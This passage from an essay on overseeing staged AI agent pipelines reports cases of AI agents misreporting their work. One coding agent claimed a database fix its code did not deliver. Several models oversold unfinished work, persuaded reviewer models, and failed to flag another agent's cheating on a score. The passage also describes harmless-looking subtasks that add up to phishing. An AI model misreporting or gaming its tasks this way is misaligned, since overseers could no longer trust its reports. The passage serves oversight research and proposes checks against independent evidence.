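Even if each stage's reasoning is clear, the state carried to the next stage may be an inaccurate record of it. An overseer who read only TruSuCo's untrained summaries could not have told which facts did not match the original reasoning. OpenAI's compaction item is encrypted, so an overseer couldn't read the carried state at all.

Agents' reports on their own work have similar faults. In one case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), a user asked an agent to repair a program that could not find its database tables. The agent reported a fix, but its new code discarded all the SQL commands that were supposed to set up the tables. Another agent that started from this report would assume the database worked.

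*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which about 23% of the misalignment episodes were inaccurate self-reporting. It also cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. The size of the problem is uncertain because, according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), nearly all the evidence that agents' reports are unreliable comes from expert review or a single AI judge, with little checking of individual claims against human labels.

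Misleading reports can also persuade a model that is supposed to check them. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, hard, unsupervised tasks. The models often oversold unfinished work, and their write-ups sometimes convinced separate reviewers. This occasionally happened even when the researcher had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred.

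In one case, several agents worked in parallel on raising a score, and one of them blatantly cheated. A researcher asked another model to combine their approaches and describe the differences, but the model did not clearly flag the cheating. It identified the problem at once when asked, but by then the researcher had wasted time having it refine the combined version.

The researcher's remedy also used staging. A planning agent split the work into smaller tasks and added new ones for anything missing. Adding a reviewer often helped when a new worker with a fresh context took over afterwards. Reviews worked better with instructions not to trust existing descriptions and to look for a named type of cheating. This setup mostly fixed the problem of unfinished work but made everything slower. Redwood Research presents these as impressions from unusually demanding use. The author thought it about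 70% likely that this exact behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year.

An overseer does not have to rely on the summary, because a context reset removes text only from the model's input, and the software can keep the full record elsewhere. The overseer can then check important claims against the original reasoning or, better, against evidence that the agent did not write. In the database case, running the program and looking for the tables would have exposed the false report.

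### Sound steps and a bad plan

A series of acceptable steps can produce something an overseer would reject. Suppose one stage collects the names of a company's employees, another writes a polite email about a password update, and a third builds a login page in the company's colours. Each could be ordinary office work, but together they could be a phishing attack.

The same problem can arise without bad intent, as when MAKER's votes approve every move of a strategy that leads to the wrong peg.

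Ought treats dividing a task as another subtask, which people can supervise like the rest. In its example of a system that gives business advice, a human supervisor judges proposed actions in advance, using AI tools to help examine their likely effects. The supervisor therefore also approves the plan, and in the phishing case would see all three jobs together.

Someone still has to understand how the parts fit together, which gets harder as the task grows. If a reviewer model reads the full record, it has to work through the kind of long context that stages are supposed to avoid, but if it reads only the summaries, it can miss whatever they leave out.
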